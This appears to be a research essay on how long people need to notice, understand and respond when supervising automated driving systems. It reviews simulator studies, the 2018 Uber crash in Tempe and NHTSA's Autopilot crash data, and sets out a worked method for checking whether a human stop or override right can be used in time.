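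Drivers don't always respond faster in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from the 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, which is less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' data. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, also cite evidence that drivers respond faster on the road. But drivers in a real car on the Swedish test track needed more than four seconds to switch off the automation. The procedure and the choice of endpoint can affect the measured time as much as whether the car is real.

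In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) gave 30 drivers four alerts each on public roads. Every driver switched off the automation within 10 seconds. This result is reassuring about routine handovers, but 30 people are too few to show how often a driver would fail to respond at all. The drivers had also been using the automation for only five or six minutes before an alert, and they were already looking at the road for 38 per cent of the alerts.

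Recommended time budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds in the studies that Liang and colleagues compare. Driving speed explains part of the disagreement. One team found that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h. Researchers also judge success differently, as some look for collisions or harsh braking while others ask people how they felt. In one study, older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15, but this preference doesn't show that they would have crashed with 15.

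Liang and colleagues propose that how well drivers take over follows an upside-down U as the time budget grows. With too little time, drivers overreact or even crash. Results improve as drivers get more time to understand the road and steer, then gradually worsen once the budget is longer than they need, for example because they may treat a very early alert as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues drew this hypothesis from the literature, and nobody has yet measured the curve's exact shape.

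However, the short end of the curve is more dangerous than the long end. Much of the decline at the long end comes from inefficiency and discomfort, and Liang and colleagues expect safety to remain high there. A regulator who is unsure how much time drivers need should therefore generally prefer a time budget that is somewhat too long over one that is too short.

Some cars give too little warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations beyond the limits of their automation. One alerted the driver an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The fastest group average in Zhang and colleagues' data, 0.69 seconds, is longer than both, so a driver who waited for the alert would almost certainly have been too late to keep the car in its lane. A driver who was watching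 the road might have noticed the drift earlier, and leaving a lane doesn't always cause a crash.

### Fitting the time budget to the driver

If people and situations vary so much, a car could in principle give each driver a different amount of time. This is the idea behind an *adaptive time budget*:

**time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer**

The *takeover buffer* is the time left for the manoeuvre after the driver starts to act. A car might predict takeover time using cameras that track the driver's gaze, sensors in the wheel and pedals, and information about the traffic. If it detected a driver holding a phone, for example, it could sound the alert earlier.

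The Delft experiment compared buffers of different lengths to find the right one. Drivers did best with about five to six seconds. They were more satisfied, felt less at risk and braked less hard than drivers with shorter buffers. Nobody crashed, but most people wanted more than the seven seconds they had in total. Heavier traffic made the takeovers rougher and the drivers more worried, even with the same time budget.

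Every alert came seven seconds before the obstacle, so drivers had a buffer of five or six seconds only if they responded within one or two seconds. The result therefore doesn't prove that a buffer that long makes a takeover safer. It may partly mean that quick drivers did better, or that people respond faster in easy situations. A stronger test would vary the buffer independently of how quickly the driver responds. Liang and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that offered buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, in which drivers preferred four.

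Liang and colleagues derived a rule from the drivers' stated preferences. The car adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds if it is longer. A driver with a predicted time of 2 seconds would get 8.35 seconds in total, and one with a predicted time of 4 seconds would get 9.30.

Around the threshold, the rule can give a slower driver less time than a faster one. A driver with a predicted time of 2.9 seconds would get 9.25 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds would get only 8.40 seconds. A manufacturer would presumably want to correct this by smoothing out the drop.

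The rule came closer than a fixed budget of seven seconds to the time drivers said they wanted, reducing the average gap by 13 per cent. This gain is modest, and a longer fixed budget might have done nearly as well, because most drivers wanted more than seven seconds. The drivers never experienced a budget that changed from one alert to the next, so the experiment can't show whether they would find this helpful or confusing.

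An adaptive budget also requires the car to detect situations it can't handle early enough. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 194 metres in seven seconds and 258 metres in 9.3. If its sensors can't identify the problem from that far away, an estimate that the driver would like more time is of little use. Liang and colleagues intend their method mainly for non-urgent situations. They say that when another car suddenly cuts in, the system should alert the driver or take evasive action immediately.

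## How long people take to notice a failure without an alert

In most takeover experiments, drivers hear a beep when they need to act. A supervisor with a stop button often gets no alert, because software that misreads the road may not detect its own mistake. Researchers call it a *silent failure* when the system keeps running without an alert and the person has to notice the problem.

A silent failure can look like normal operation until very late. Suppose a car with Level 2 automation is approaching a stationary lorry that the driver can see from ten seconds away. If the car normally holds its speed until four seconds before it would reach an obstacle and then brakes, nothing looks wrong for the first six seconds. The driver may therefore spend more than half of the available time waiting for the car to brake. She could brake early every time, but then the automation would be of little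 use to her.

### Long, quiet drives and growing trust

People also get worse at watching the longer they do it. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which drivers pressed a button when they spotted a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Overall, people supervising a Level 2 system did about as well as people driving manually, but their performance fell more steeply as the drive went on. They raised more false alarms and got worse at telling hazards from harmless events.

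In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) asked 30 Volvo employees to supervise a car as it followed another around a test track for half an hour. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. The longest glance lasted almost 40 seconds, and one participant was asleep when an obstacle appeared.

The car's almost perfect driving until then was part of the problem, because each uneventful minute gives a supervisor more reason to trust the system and less reason to check it. The more reliable a system is, the less closely people watch it and the less able they are to step in when it fails, which psychologists call an *irony of automation*. A very reliable system may still be safer overall because it fails so rarely, but its supervisor is a weaker safeguard against the failures that remain.

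### Seeing the obstacle and still hitting it

In two further experiments with 76 other employees, Victor and colleagues tested whether making drivers watch the road would help. The car displayed a warning if the driver looked away for too long. Sixty of the drivers also had training, with videos, which explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. Half of them also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

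After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal either a filled rubbish bag or an inflatable car. The drivers had been able to glimpse the obstacle on a bend 14 seconds before they would reach it, and now had a full view for about three seconds. Their own car neither braked nor warned them, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. Reminders to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Of the 30 drivers who received reminders, nine crashed, seven with their hands on the wheel.

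The warnings kept people's eyes on the road most of the time. Brief distraction may still explain some crashes. In the last experiment, 38 per cent of the drivers who crashed glanced away at least once in the final five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of the others. But all the drivers who crashed had looked towards the obstacle. When Victor and colleagues interviewed them, most said they had realised too late that they needed to act, often because they trusted the car to brake or steer. The drivers who crashed rated their trust at 6.2 out of 7 on average, while those who avoided the obstacle rated theirs at 3.8.

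To notice the failure, the drivers therefore had to see the obstacle and then realize that the car wasn't going to avoid it. A system that tracks drivers' eyes can check only whether they saw the obstacle.

The 28 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to public roads. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, the obstacles were soft, and two of those who crashed said they chose not to intervene. The other 55 drivers avoided the obstacle, so three seconds was enough for most people.

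### Later reactions even when drivers expect trouble

Drivers who expect failures also react late, so overtrust can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues told 48 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds that their automated car couldn't respond to any hazard. The drivers then met a real or potential hazard about once a minute. They mostly looked at the hazards as early as they did when driving manually, but they braked or steered later. The table shows the average time of their first reaction, relative to the moment a potential hazard became a real one, for example when a pedestrian started to cross.

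| Hazard | Driving manually | Supervising, hands off the wheel | Delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.64 s before | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

People who are driving tend to slow down as a precaution, whereas supervisors wait to see what happens. The drivers' instructions to keep the automation on as much as possible may have encouraged the waiting. Many real supervisors have a similar incentive to wait, because an unnecessary stop delays passengers or halts production.

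In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 48 drivers more time to notice a failure. After practising with one failure, each driver faced six without an alert in a simulated city. The hazard, or a clue to it such as a parked car that might hide a pedestrian, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. Drivers failed to take over in about 15 per cent of the events, and when they did take over, it was on average only 1.1 seconds before the car would have crashed. They took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about a second later if the hazard was hidden at first.

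Even the 85 per cent success rate is probably too high. The simulator paused and recorded the collision as avoided as soon as a driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake beyond 10 per cent. A real car would still have had to brake or swerve in the time left.

Some of the drivers had a display that outlined every object the car had detected, so they could see the failure when a pedestrian had no outline. These drivers reported better situation awareness than those with no display, and drivers with better situation awareness took over more often. With only 12 drivers per display, the evidence is tentative, but it makes sense that a supervisor can notice a fault sooner if the designer gives it an outward sign.

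Another option is to keep the person physically involved. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) had 24 people overtake traffic in a simulated car that sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Drivers responded much faster when they and the automation shared the steering continuously than when the automation steered until they took over. The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers detected the start of a response differently in the two modes. They also describe their results as preliminary.

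In this experiment, drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report more control over the car. They may have felt less need to hurry, but a feeling of control is poor evidence that a person can intervene in time. This is a problem for anyone who judges a stop button by asking its users.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

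| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---:|---|---|
| About 6 s | Is reaching 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Is looking down |
| 5.2 s | Laser sensors register an unknown, stationary object | Is looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Is looking down |
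| 2.6 s | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Is looking down |
| 1.5 s | The software registers an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer around it | Is looking down |
| 1.2 s | The software predicts a collision but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Is looking down |
| About 1 s | Braking is still on hold | Looks up at the road |
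| 0.2 s | An alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Is travelling at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0.7 s after impact | Is travelling at 37 mph | Brakes |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. None of this was visible from the driver's seat. The car stayed in its lane at a steady speed, as it would have on an empty road, so the only sign of danger was the pedestrian.

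NTSB investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from then on she was where a driver would normally look. By the investigators' figures, the car would have stopped in time if full braking had begun about two seconds before impact.

That deadline may be too early. At the braking rate that police measured on this road, a car travelling at 44 mph needs about 21 metres to stop, a distance it covers in about 1.1 seconds if it doesn't brake. If the brakes had worked at full force immediately, the operator could therefore have braked as late as about 1.1 seconds before impact and still stopped in time. Volvo's simulations also suggest a later deadline. In them, the car's original emergency brakes, which Uber had switched off, came on 1.4 seconds before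 impact and prevented the collision in 17 out of 20 variations. On either estimate, the operator looked up too late or almost too late to do anything.

About 19 minutes earlier, the system had warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. If she had responded as quickly to an alert at the first radar detection, she would have had time to brake. But the software had not yet identified a hazard at that point, so there was nothing to trigger an alert.

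The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards the console for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB also treated long distraction as a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. The operator had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had cameras that could have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Five months before the crash, the company had also begun testing with one operator per car instead of two.

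### The record of Level 2 crashes

Privately owned cars show a similar pattern. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, its Level 2 system, hit a lorry in Florida. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) concluded that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds, but the driver neither braked nor steered away. Fortune (2022) describes a fatal 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which neither the driver nor Autopilot reacted to a lorry crossing the road.

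The largest review is NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Investigators examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, 446 of them in detail. In 109 frontal crashes, they could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. More than half of these drivers had at least five seconds, with the hazard visible for ten seconds or more in 19 crashes and for five to ten seconds in 40. It was visible for two to five seconds in 42 crashes and for less than two seconds in 8.

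Few drivers used the time they had to react. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, and 78 per cent steered that late or not at all. NHTSA doesn't break these responses down by how long the hazard was visible, so some of the late reactions may come from crashes where the driver had little time to see it. But few hazards were visible for under two seconds, so those crashes can't explain most of the late reactions.

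The drivers had passed Tesla's engagement checks, much as drivers on Volvo's test track crashed with their hands on the wheel. Autopilot's design may also have discouraged drivers from staying involved. It resisted small steering corrections and stopped steering if the driver persisted, whereas the competing systems that NHTSA tested paused and then resumed by themselves.

In another 55 crashes, drivers appear to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while the car continued to control its speed. In 43 of these, the crash came less than five seconds later. A driver who believes the car is steering has to notice the drift before she can correct it.

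These crashes all happened before Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen its controls on driver attention, so they can't show how well later versions work.

### How often drivers do step in

NHTSA's 82 per cent figure covers only drivers who crashed, so it can't be used to estimate how often supervision fails. Crash files leave out drivers who braked in time. Even if drivers caught 99 out of 100 failures that came without an alert, the files would still be full of drivers who braked late.

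Wang and Zhou's recordings from real roads show that drivers do step in, but not every takeover corrects a failure. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* includes a Tesla user's account of switching Autopilot off by accident while trying to prove that their hands were on the wheel. To calculate a success rate, researchers would also need to know how many failures drivers missed, including those that caused no harm.

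Even the number of crashes is uncertain. The automatic crash reports Tesla receives are mostly for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes reported to US police.

How quickly people notice a failure also depends on its type. Drivers feel sudden braking at once, which gives them a chance to respond. NHTSA investigated complaints that Teslas were braking suddenly for no visible reason and closed the inquiry, citing a "low demonstrated hazard". That finding doesn't prove that drivers prevented crashes, since unnecessary braking may be less dangerous than failing to brake.

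Experiments answer the objection better, because researchers count the successes as well as the failures. On Volvo's test track, 72 per cent of drivers avoided the obstacle, and drivers in Wang and colleagues' simulator took over in about 85 per cent of events. Most people notice most failures, at least when they know researchers are watching. But many act with little time to spare, even when the hazard has been visible for eight seconds or more. A manufacturer that relies on supervisors having ten seconds to press a stop button should therefore measure how much of that time they use, and count those who never press it.

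## How long people take to understand the situation

A supervisor who has noticed that something is wrong may not yet know what it is or what to do about it. Researchers have measured how long it takes to understand a situation mostly by testing drivers' situation awareness at different times after an alert.

### Three levels of awareness and how to measure them

Most of these researchers use a model by the engineer Mica Endsley, which divides situation awareness into three levels. On a motorway, a driver might see that a car in the next lane is indicating (*perception*), realise that it is about to move in front of her (*comprehension*) and expect to have to brake to make room for it (*projection*). She can see the indicator and still misunderstand it, for example if she thinks the other driver has left it on by mistake.

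The most common way to measure awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning, hide the scene and ask questions about it. In *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness*, Tan and Zhang asked participants whether a nearby car had its turn signal on, what its driver intended to do and how the participants needed to respond. Critics object that these questions largely test memory. Defenders reply that people who score well on them also tend to perform the task better.

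Other researchers track drivers' eyes to see whether they look where a hazard might emerge. This method doesn't depend on memory, but people can look at a hazard without realising that they need to act, as the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track did.

### Positions before speeds

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people 24 animated videos of a three-lane motorway, seen from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane. The videos lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars. After each video, participants rebuilt the final scene by placing cars on a view from above, and marked each car as slower than their own, faster or equally fast.

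People learned some things much sooner than others. They placed cars in the correct lane as well after 3 seconds as after 20. Their count of the cars stopped improving at about 7 seconds and their estimates of distance at about 12, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues suggest that people have to find the cars before they can track how each one moves.

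A driver probably needs less than twenty seconds to see that another car is approaching dangerously fast. The other cars' speeds in these videos differed from the participant's own by at most 9 km/h, which is hard to judge at any viewing time. On the other hand, the task mainly tested perception, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Participants didn't have to work out which cars mattered or respond to them.

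Tan and Zhang asked about all three levels, and their participants needed longer. Thirty people played a game on their phones while watching a video of an automated car approaching a motorway exit. The car signalled them to take over between 6 and 60 seconds before the exit, and they pressed a key when they felt ready. Their answers to the questions generally improved with longer warnings, up to somewhere between 16 and 30 seconds.

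Extra time helped perception more than comprehension. With a minute's warning, people answered 80 per cent of the perception questions correctly but only 56 per cent of the comprehension questions. Answers were slightly better when people pressed the key closer to the exit, so some of them may have taken over too early to see what the other drivers would do. The exits were planned and nobody was in danger, so these times may not apply to emergencies.

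### Whether danger speeds up understanding

An imminent hazard could help a driver by giving her a reason to make sense of the scene. Expert chess players remember positions from real games better than random arrangements because real positions contain patterns that are meaningful to them. A stationary car ahead might give a traffic scene a meaningful pattern in the same way.

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over!*, showed 28 videos to each of 32 students. In 16 of the videos, the car ahead braked to a standstill in the participant's lane. The students rated these videos as much more dangerous than the others, and their pupils widened. But in videos of 3 to 9 seconds, they reconstructed the traffic scene no better when there was a hazard than when there was none.

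In one-second videos, participants were worse at indicating where the other cars were when there was a hazard. Only 10 per cent were looking in the rear-view mirror at the end of these videos, compared with 48 per cent when there was no hazard. Lu and colleagues compare this to how witnesses to a crime may stare at the weapon and miss the rest of the scene. A driver who stares at the obstacle can easily miss a car beside her that makes swerving unsafe.

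### Hazards that are not yet visible

Some hazards are only possibilities when the driver takes over. For example, a lorry parked beside a pedestrian crossing may hide a pedestrian. Researchers call this a *latent hazard*, and a driver needs comprehension and projection to recognise it because no pedestrian is visible yet.

In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016), Samuel and colleagues had drivers do a task in a simulated car for more than a minute without looking at the road. The drivers then took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. People who had driven manually throughout detected nearly 40 per cent more hazards than those who took control 4 seconds before. Drivers needed at least 8 seconds' warning to detect a hidden pedestrian as reliably as the manual drivers did.

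Vlakveld and colleagues (2018) compared takeover warnings of 4 and 6 seconds. Fifty people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself, and had to take over as they approached each of eight latent hazards. Those given 4 seconds looked at 29 per cent of the hazards, and those given 6 seconds looked at 47 per cent. There was no comparison group of people driving manually, so automation may not explain all of the missed hazards.

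One experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Minimum Time to Situational Awareness During Transfer of Control* (2020), Knodler, Fitzpatrick and colleagues gave 21 young drivers 6 seconds' warning after they had played solitaire, read, held a mock phone call or done nothing in particular. The distracting tasks had no statistically significant effect on how well the drivers anticipated hazards, and the researchers suggested that 6 seconds is enough.

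The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Everybody had the same 6 seconds, including the people without a task, so the whole group could have been less aware than manual drivers without the researchers noticing. The signal to take over also came with a hazard warning, so drivers knew there was something to look for. With only 21 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of distraction.

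### Steering safely and settling down

A driver taking over from automation can sometimes manage the next few seconds with very little understanding of the situation. Mok and colleagues (2015) switched off a simulated car's automation 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a bend where roadworks closed one lane. The 27 drivers had nothing else to do and mostly watched the road. Everyone with 5 or 8 seconds stayed between the traffic cones, but three of the nine people with 2 seconds did not. In a later experiment, *Tunneled In* (2017), 30 drivers were playing a game on a tablet when the automation switched off. Few of those with 2 seconds got through safely, while most of those with 5 or 8 did.

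Five seconds was therefore enough for most drivers to get through the roadworks, although drivers in Samuel and colleagues' study needed 8 seconds to anticipate a hidden pedestrian. The difference is probably due in large part to the tasks, because the cones showed drivers where to steer but there was no cue to the pedestrian.

Drivers take much longer to regain steady control of the car. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. They switched off the automation either every six minutes or when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. Drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then many, and their control settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers steered better when they could predict the switch-off.

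The 40 seconds do not measure how long a driver needs to avoid a collision, because the motorway curved gently and nothing forced the drivers to act quickly during the handover. Merat and colleagues measured steering and gaze, which are only indirect evidence of what drivers understood. Their result is more relevant to later hazards, since a driver who has just dealt with one may still be unsteady when she meets another.

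### Acting before understanding

People can usually move their hands faster than they can understand a traffic scene. Lu and colleagues describe an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which drivers, on average, looked up 0.5 seconds after the alert, put their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, and checked a mirror after about 3 seconds.

After each video, the students in the 2020 experiment also had to choose whether to swerve left, swerve right, only brake or leave the automation on. The right choice depended on whether other cars blocked one lane, both lanes or neither. The table shows their answers to the videos with a hazard, leaving out 14 cases in which they didn't answer in time.

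| Where there was room to swerve | Correct choice | Braked although a lane was free | Swerved into an occupied lane | Saw no need to act | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left only | 99 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 125 |
| Right only | 90 | 27 | 4 | 5 | 126 |
| Left or right | 92 | 26 | 0 | 4 | 122 |
| Neither (braking was correct) | 107 | – | 12 | 6 | 125 |
| **All** | **388** | **76** | **16** | **18** | **498** |

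The students recognised that they had to act in 96 per cent of these cases but chose a correct action in only 78 per cent. In most of the mistakes, they braked when they should have swerved. Braking is understandable for someone who isn't sure which lane is free, but it could not have prevented the crash. The videos ended about 20 metres from the stationary car, at 100 km/h, so even with full braking immediately, the driver's car would have hit it at roughly 75 km/h.

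Real drivers might do worse, because the students had up to five seconds to choose after the video ended. They took about two seconds on average, but the car would have reached the obstacle in 0.7 seconds. Swerving that late in a real car would also have been extremely difficult, so the answers are better evidence of what people would choose than of what they could carry out.

Students sometimes made good decisions without awareness that they could report afterwards. Of the 90 correct choices to swerve right, 31 per cent came from students who then failed to place a car close by in the left lane. Some may have guessed, and others may have used information that they forgot a few seconds later. A driver can therefore act correctly despite scoring poorly on an awareness test, so the time at which awareness levels off is not a strict minimum for the "understanding" step in the time test.

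However, drivers need more time than it takes to touch the controls. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that researchers recommend with how quickly drivers took over in the same studies. Drivers took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budgets exceeded that time by 6 seconds on average. Even the common budget of 7 seconds may be too short for good awareness of the situation, according to one of the experiments they reviewed.

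### What a stop and an override require

A person who overrides a system has to know the correct alternative, which in the videos meant knowing which lane was free. Stopping the system only requires judging that a stop is safer than letting it continue. An analyst applying the time test should therefore estimate separately, for each kind of intervention, how long people need to understand the situation.

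A stop button might avoid the problem, because the supervisor can press it without working out what to do instead. The students' answers give this idea some support, since the students were much better at recognising a need to act than at choosing the action. They also chose to intervene in only 8 per cent of the videos without a hazard, so a stop button wouldn't have led to constant false alarms.

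The argument works well for software that ranks job applicants, because stopping it is safe in almost any situation. The designer can establish this in advance, so an employee who suspects a fault doesn't have to work out whether stopping the software is safe.

A simple stop button works badly for a car on a motorway because it could leave the car standing still in its lane, which was the hazard in the students' videos. Sometimes the correct response is to speed up, as when a traffic jam clears in one of the scenarios in the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025). A supervisor in a moving car needs time to take in the surrounding traffic before she can tell whether stopping is safe.

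The chance to stop a system can also pass sooner than the chance to override it. A car braking hard from 100 km/h needs nearly 50 metres to stop, so the last useful moment to brake had passed well before the videos ended. Similarly, the supervisor in the driverless taxi can prevent the crash by stopping the car before it crosses into the van's path. Once it has crossed, stopping leaves it in front of the van, and somebody has to steer it back, which she can't do from the passenger seat with only a button.

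Designers can make a stop safer by programming the car to pull over onto the hard shoulder when the supervisor presses the button. She then needs to understand less about the situation, because the software must find a safe place and a clear route to it. This works well if she presses the button because a passenger is ill. If she presses it because the software is misreading the lane markings, the car may have to rely on the same faulty reading to find the hard shoulder.

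## Comparing time needed with time available

The driving experiments provide figures for the time a person needs. Applying the time test to a particular hazard then takes four steps:

1. Find the first perceptible sign of the hazard.
2. Find the last useful moment for the action that the person is able to take.
3. Subtract any part of the machine's response time that step 2 left out.
4. Compare what remains with the time a slow person needs, not an average one.

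### Working back from the crash

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 110 km/h, or 30.6 metres per second, when a stopped vehicle comes into view 150 metres ahead. The automation doesn't react. If the driver doesn't either, the car will hit the vehicle after 4.9 seconds.

Engineers call those 4.9 seconds the *time to collision*. The driver has less time than that, because the car needs room to stop. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure danger in traffic, defines a more useful quantity, the latest time at which a given manoeuvre still avoids the collision. For braking, this is the *time to brake*. To calculate it, we first need the braking distance:

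**braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 30.6² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 67 metres**

The deceleration of 7 m/s² is about 0.7 g, which most cars can reach or exceed in an emergency stop, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Engineering and Technical Concepts*. The car can therefore travel for another 2.7 seconds, or 83 metres, before it has to brake.

This figure assumes that the brakes work at full force immediately. *A Gradual Takeover Strategy of the Active Safety System* (2019) counts the braking system's reaction time separately from the driver's. If we assume a 0.2-second delay in the brakes, the driver has to press the pedal within 2.5 seconds. The 67 metres already account for the time the car spends slowing down, so subtracting that time would count it twice.

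A driver who can steer has more time. According to a formula in the review, a car needs just under a second to swerve clear of the stopped vehicle if both are 1.8 metres wide and the car accelerates sideways at 4 m/s². The driver could start to swerve almost 4 seconds after the vehicle comes into view, provided that the next lane is free and she knows it. Each manoeuvre has a deadline for starting it, and the review uses the term *time to react* for the latest deadline among all the manoeuvres considered. That deadline would be wrong for someone who has only a stop button, because she can't swerve.

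### Allowing for slow people

Liang and colleagues list the results of an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016) in which young drivers with no other task took over in heavy traffic after an audible alert. They took 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, we can estimate how long the slowest drivers would take:

**σ² = ln(1 + (1.17 ÷ 3.52)²) ≈ 0.105, so σ ≈ 0.324**

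**μ = ln(3.52) − σ² ÷ 2 ≈ 1.206**

**takeover time = e^(μ + zσ)**

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the times, and z depends on the percentile. For the 95th percentile, z is 1.645 and the takeover time is e^1.738, or about 5.7 seconds.

| Share of drivers who have responded | Time since the alert |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 3.3 s |
| 90% | 5.1 s |
| 95% | 5.7 s |
| 99% | 7.1 s |

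A normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, would put the 99th percentile at only 6.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that the log-normal curve fitted their data better, although they were comparing group averages.

The curve's estimates for the slowest drivers are still partly guesswork. Drivers in the experiment had a time budget of 7 seconds, so the estimate of 7.1 seconds is slightly longer than any response the researchers could have observed in time. The curve also can't predict how often drivers fall asleep, because it was fitted to people who were awake. Its formula implies that only one driver in 100,000 would take more than about 13 seconds, but one of the 30 people in the first experiment on Volvo's test track fell asleep.

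The percentile to use depends on how severe the harm is and what other safeguards exist. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, has a class for hazards that at least 90 per cent of drivers can usually control (Electronic Design, *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*). In 1,000 emergencies, a right that 90 per cent of people can use in time fails 100 times, and raising that share to 99 per cent still leaves 10 failures. If each failure could kill someone, even the 99th percentile may be too lenient.

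In the road example, the driver has 2.5 seconds to respond, and only about one in five drivers in the experiment would have responded that quickly. The average driver, who took 3.52 seconds, would still hit the stopped vehicle, but at about 74 km/h instead of 110 km/h, which could save her life.

One in five is probably too pessimistic, because people tend to respond faster when they have less time. People already driving respond even faster. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* reports that drivers took about 1.1 seconds on average to brake for an unexpected object, and 95 per cent did so within 2.0 seconds. Most people driving manually would therefore have braked in time. The response time of a driver who is supervising attentively is probably between those of the two groups, so an analyst should look for measurements of people doing the same job with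 a similar amount of time available.

### Adding the time to notice

The 5.7 seconds are measured from an alert. If a slow driver gets no alert, is looking away when the stopped vehicle comes into view, and takes 3 seconds to notice it, she would need 8.7 seconds. The table compares both times with the time available if the vehicle is visible from further away.

| Vehicle visible from | Time left to press the brake | Time needed with an immediate alert | Time needed without an alert | Outcome |
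|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 150 m | 2.5 s | 5.7 s | 8.7 s | Unusable |
| 300 m | 7.4 s | 5.7 s | 8.7 s | Usable only with an alert |
| 500 m | 14.0 s | 5.7 s | 8.7 s | Usable |

An intervention right is *usable* against a hazard if a slow person can act in time without an alert. It is *usable only with an alert* if a slow person would otherwise notice the hazard too late. It is *unusable* if a slow person would be too late even with the earliest alert the system could give, in which case preventing the harm requires something other than this person's reaction.

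If the vehicle becomes visible at 300 metres, the alert can come no more than 1.7 seconds later, so the car would have to recognise the danger from nearly 250 metres away. If the software fails silently, it gives no alert, and a person can't use a right that depends on one. A separate monitoring system could help, as long as it doesn't share the fault.

An alert can also come before the driver can see the hazard. If another vehicle reports a queue around a bend, that alert is the first perceptible sign, and the time available starts when the message arrives. Zhang and colleagues recommend such communication between vehicles, and longer-range sensors, to give drivers enough time.

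The conclusion at 500 metres depends heavily on the 3-second assumption. If a slow driver looked away for 8 seconds, as some did on Volvo's test track, she would need 13.7 seconds and would only just manage to stop.

Someone who is slow to notice may respond quickly, so adding the 95th percentile times for noticing and responding usually gives a longer time than the 95th percentile of the total. This overestimate is cautious, but it could lead an analyst to reject a right that people have time to use.

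### Common mistakes

If a hazard left 4 seconds, about 29 per cent of drivers would be too late by the same log-normal estimate, even though the average time needed is 3.52 seconds. A designer who looked only at the average could conclude that the driver has enough time. This mistake is easy to make because researchers nearly always report averages.

Treating the time until impact as the time available makes a right to stop an AI system look even more useful. Time to collision is the most widely used measure of danger, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), so an analyst may well have that number. In the road example, 88 per cent of the drivers in Körber and colleagues' experiment would have responded within the 4.9 seconds before impact. Most of them would still have crashed, because avoiding the crash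 required a response within 2.5 seconds, and only one in five drivers would have responded that quickly.

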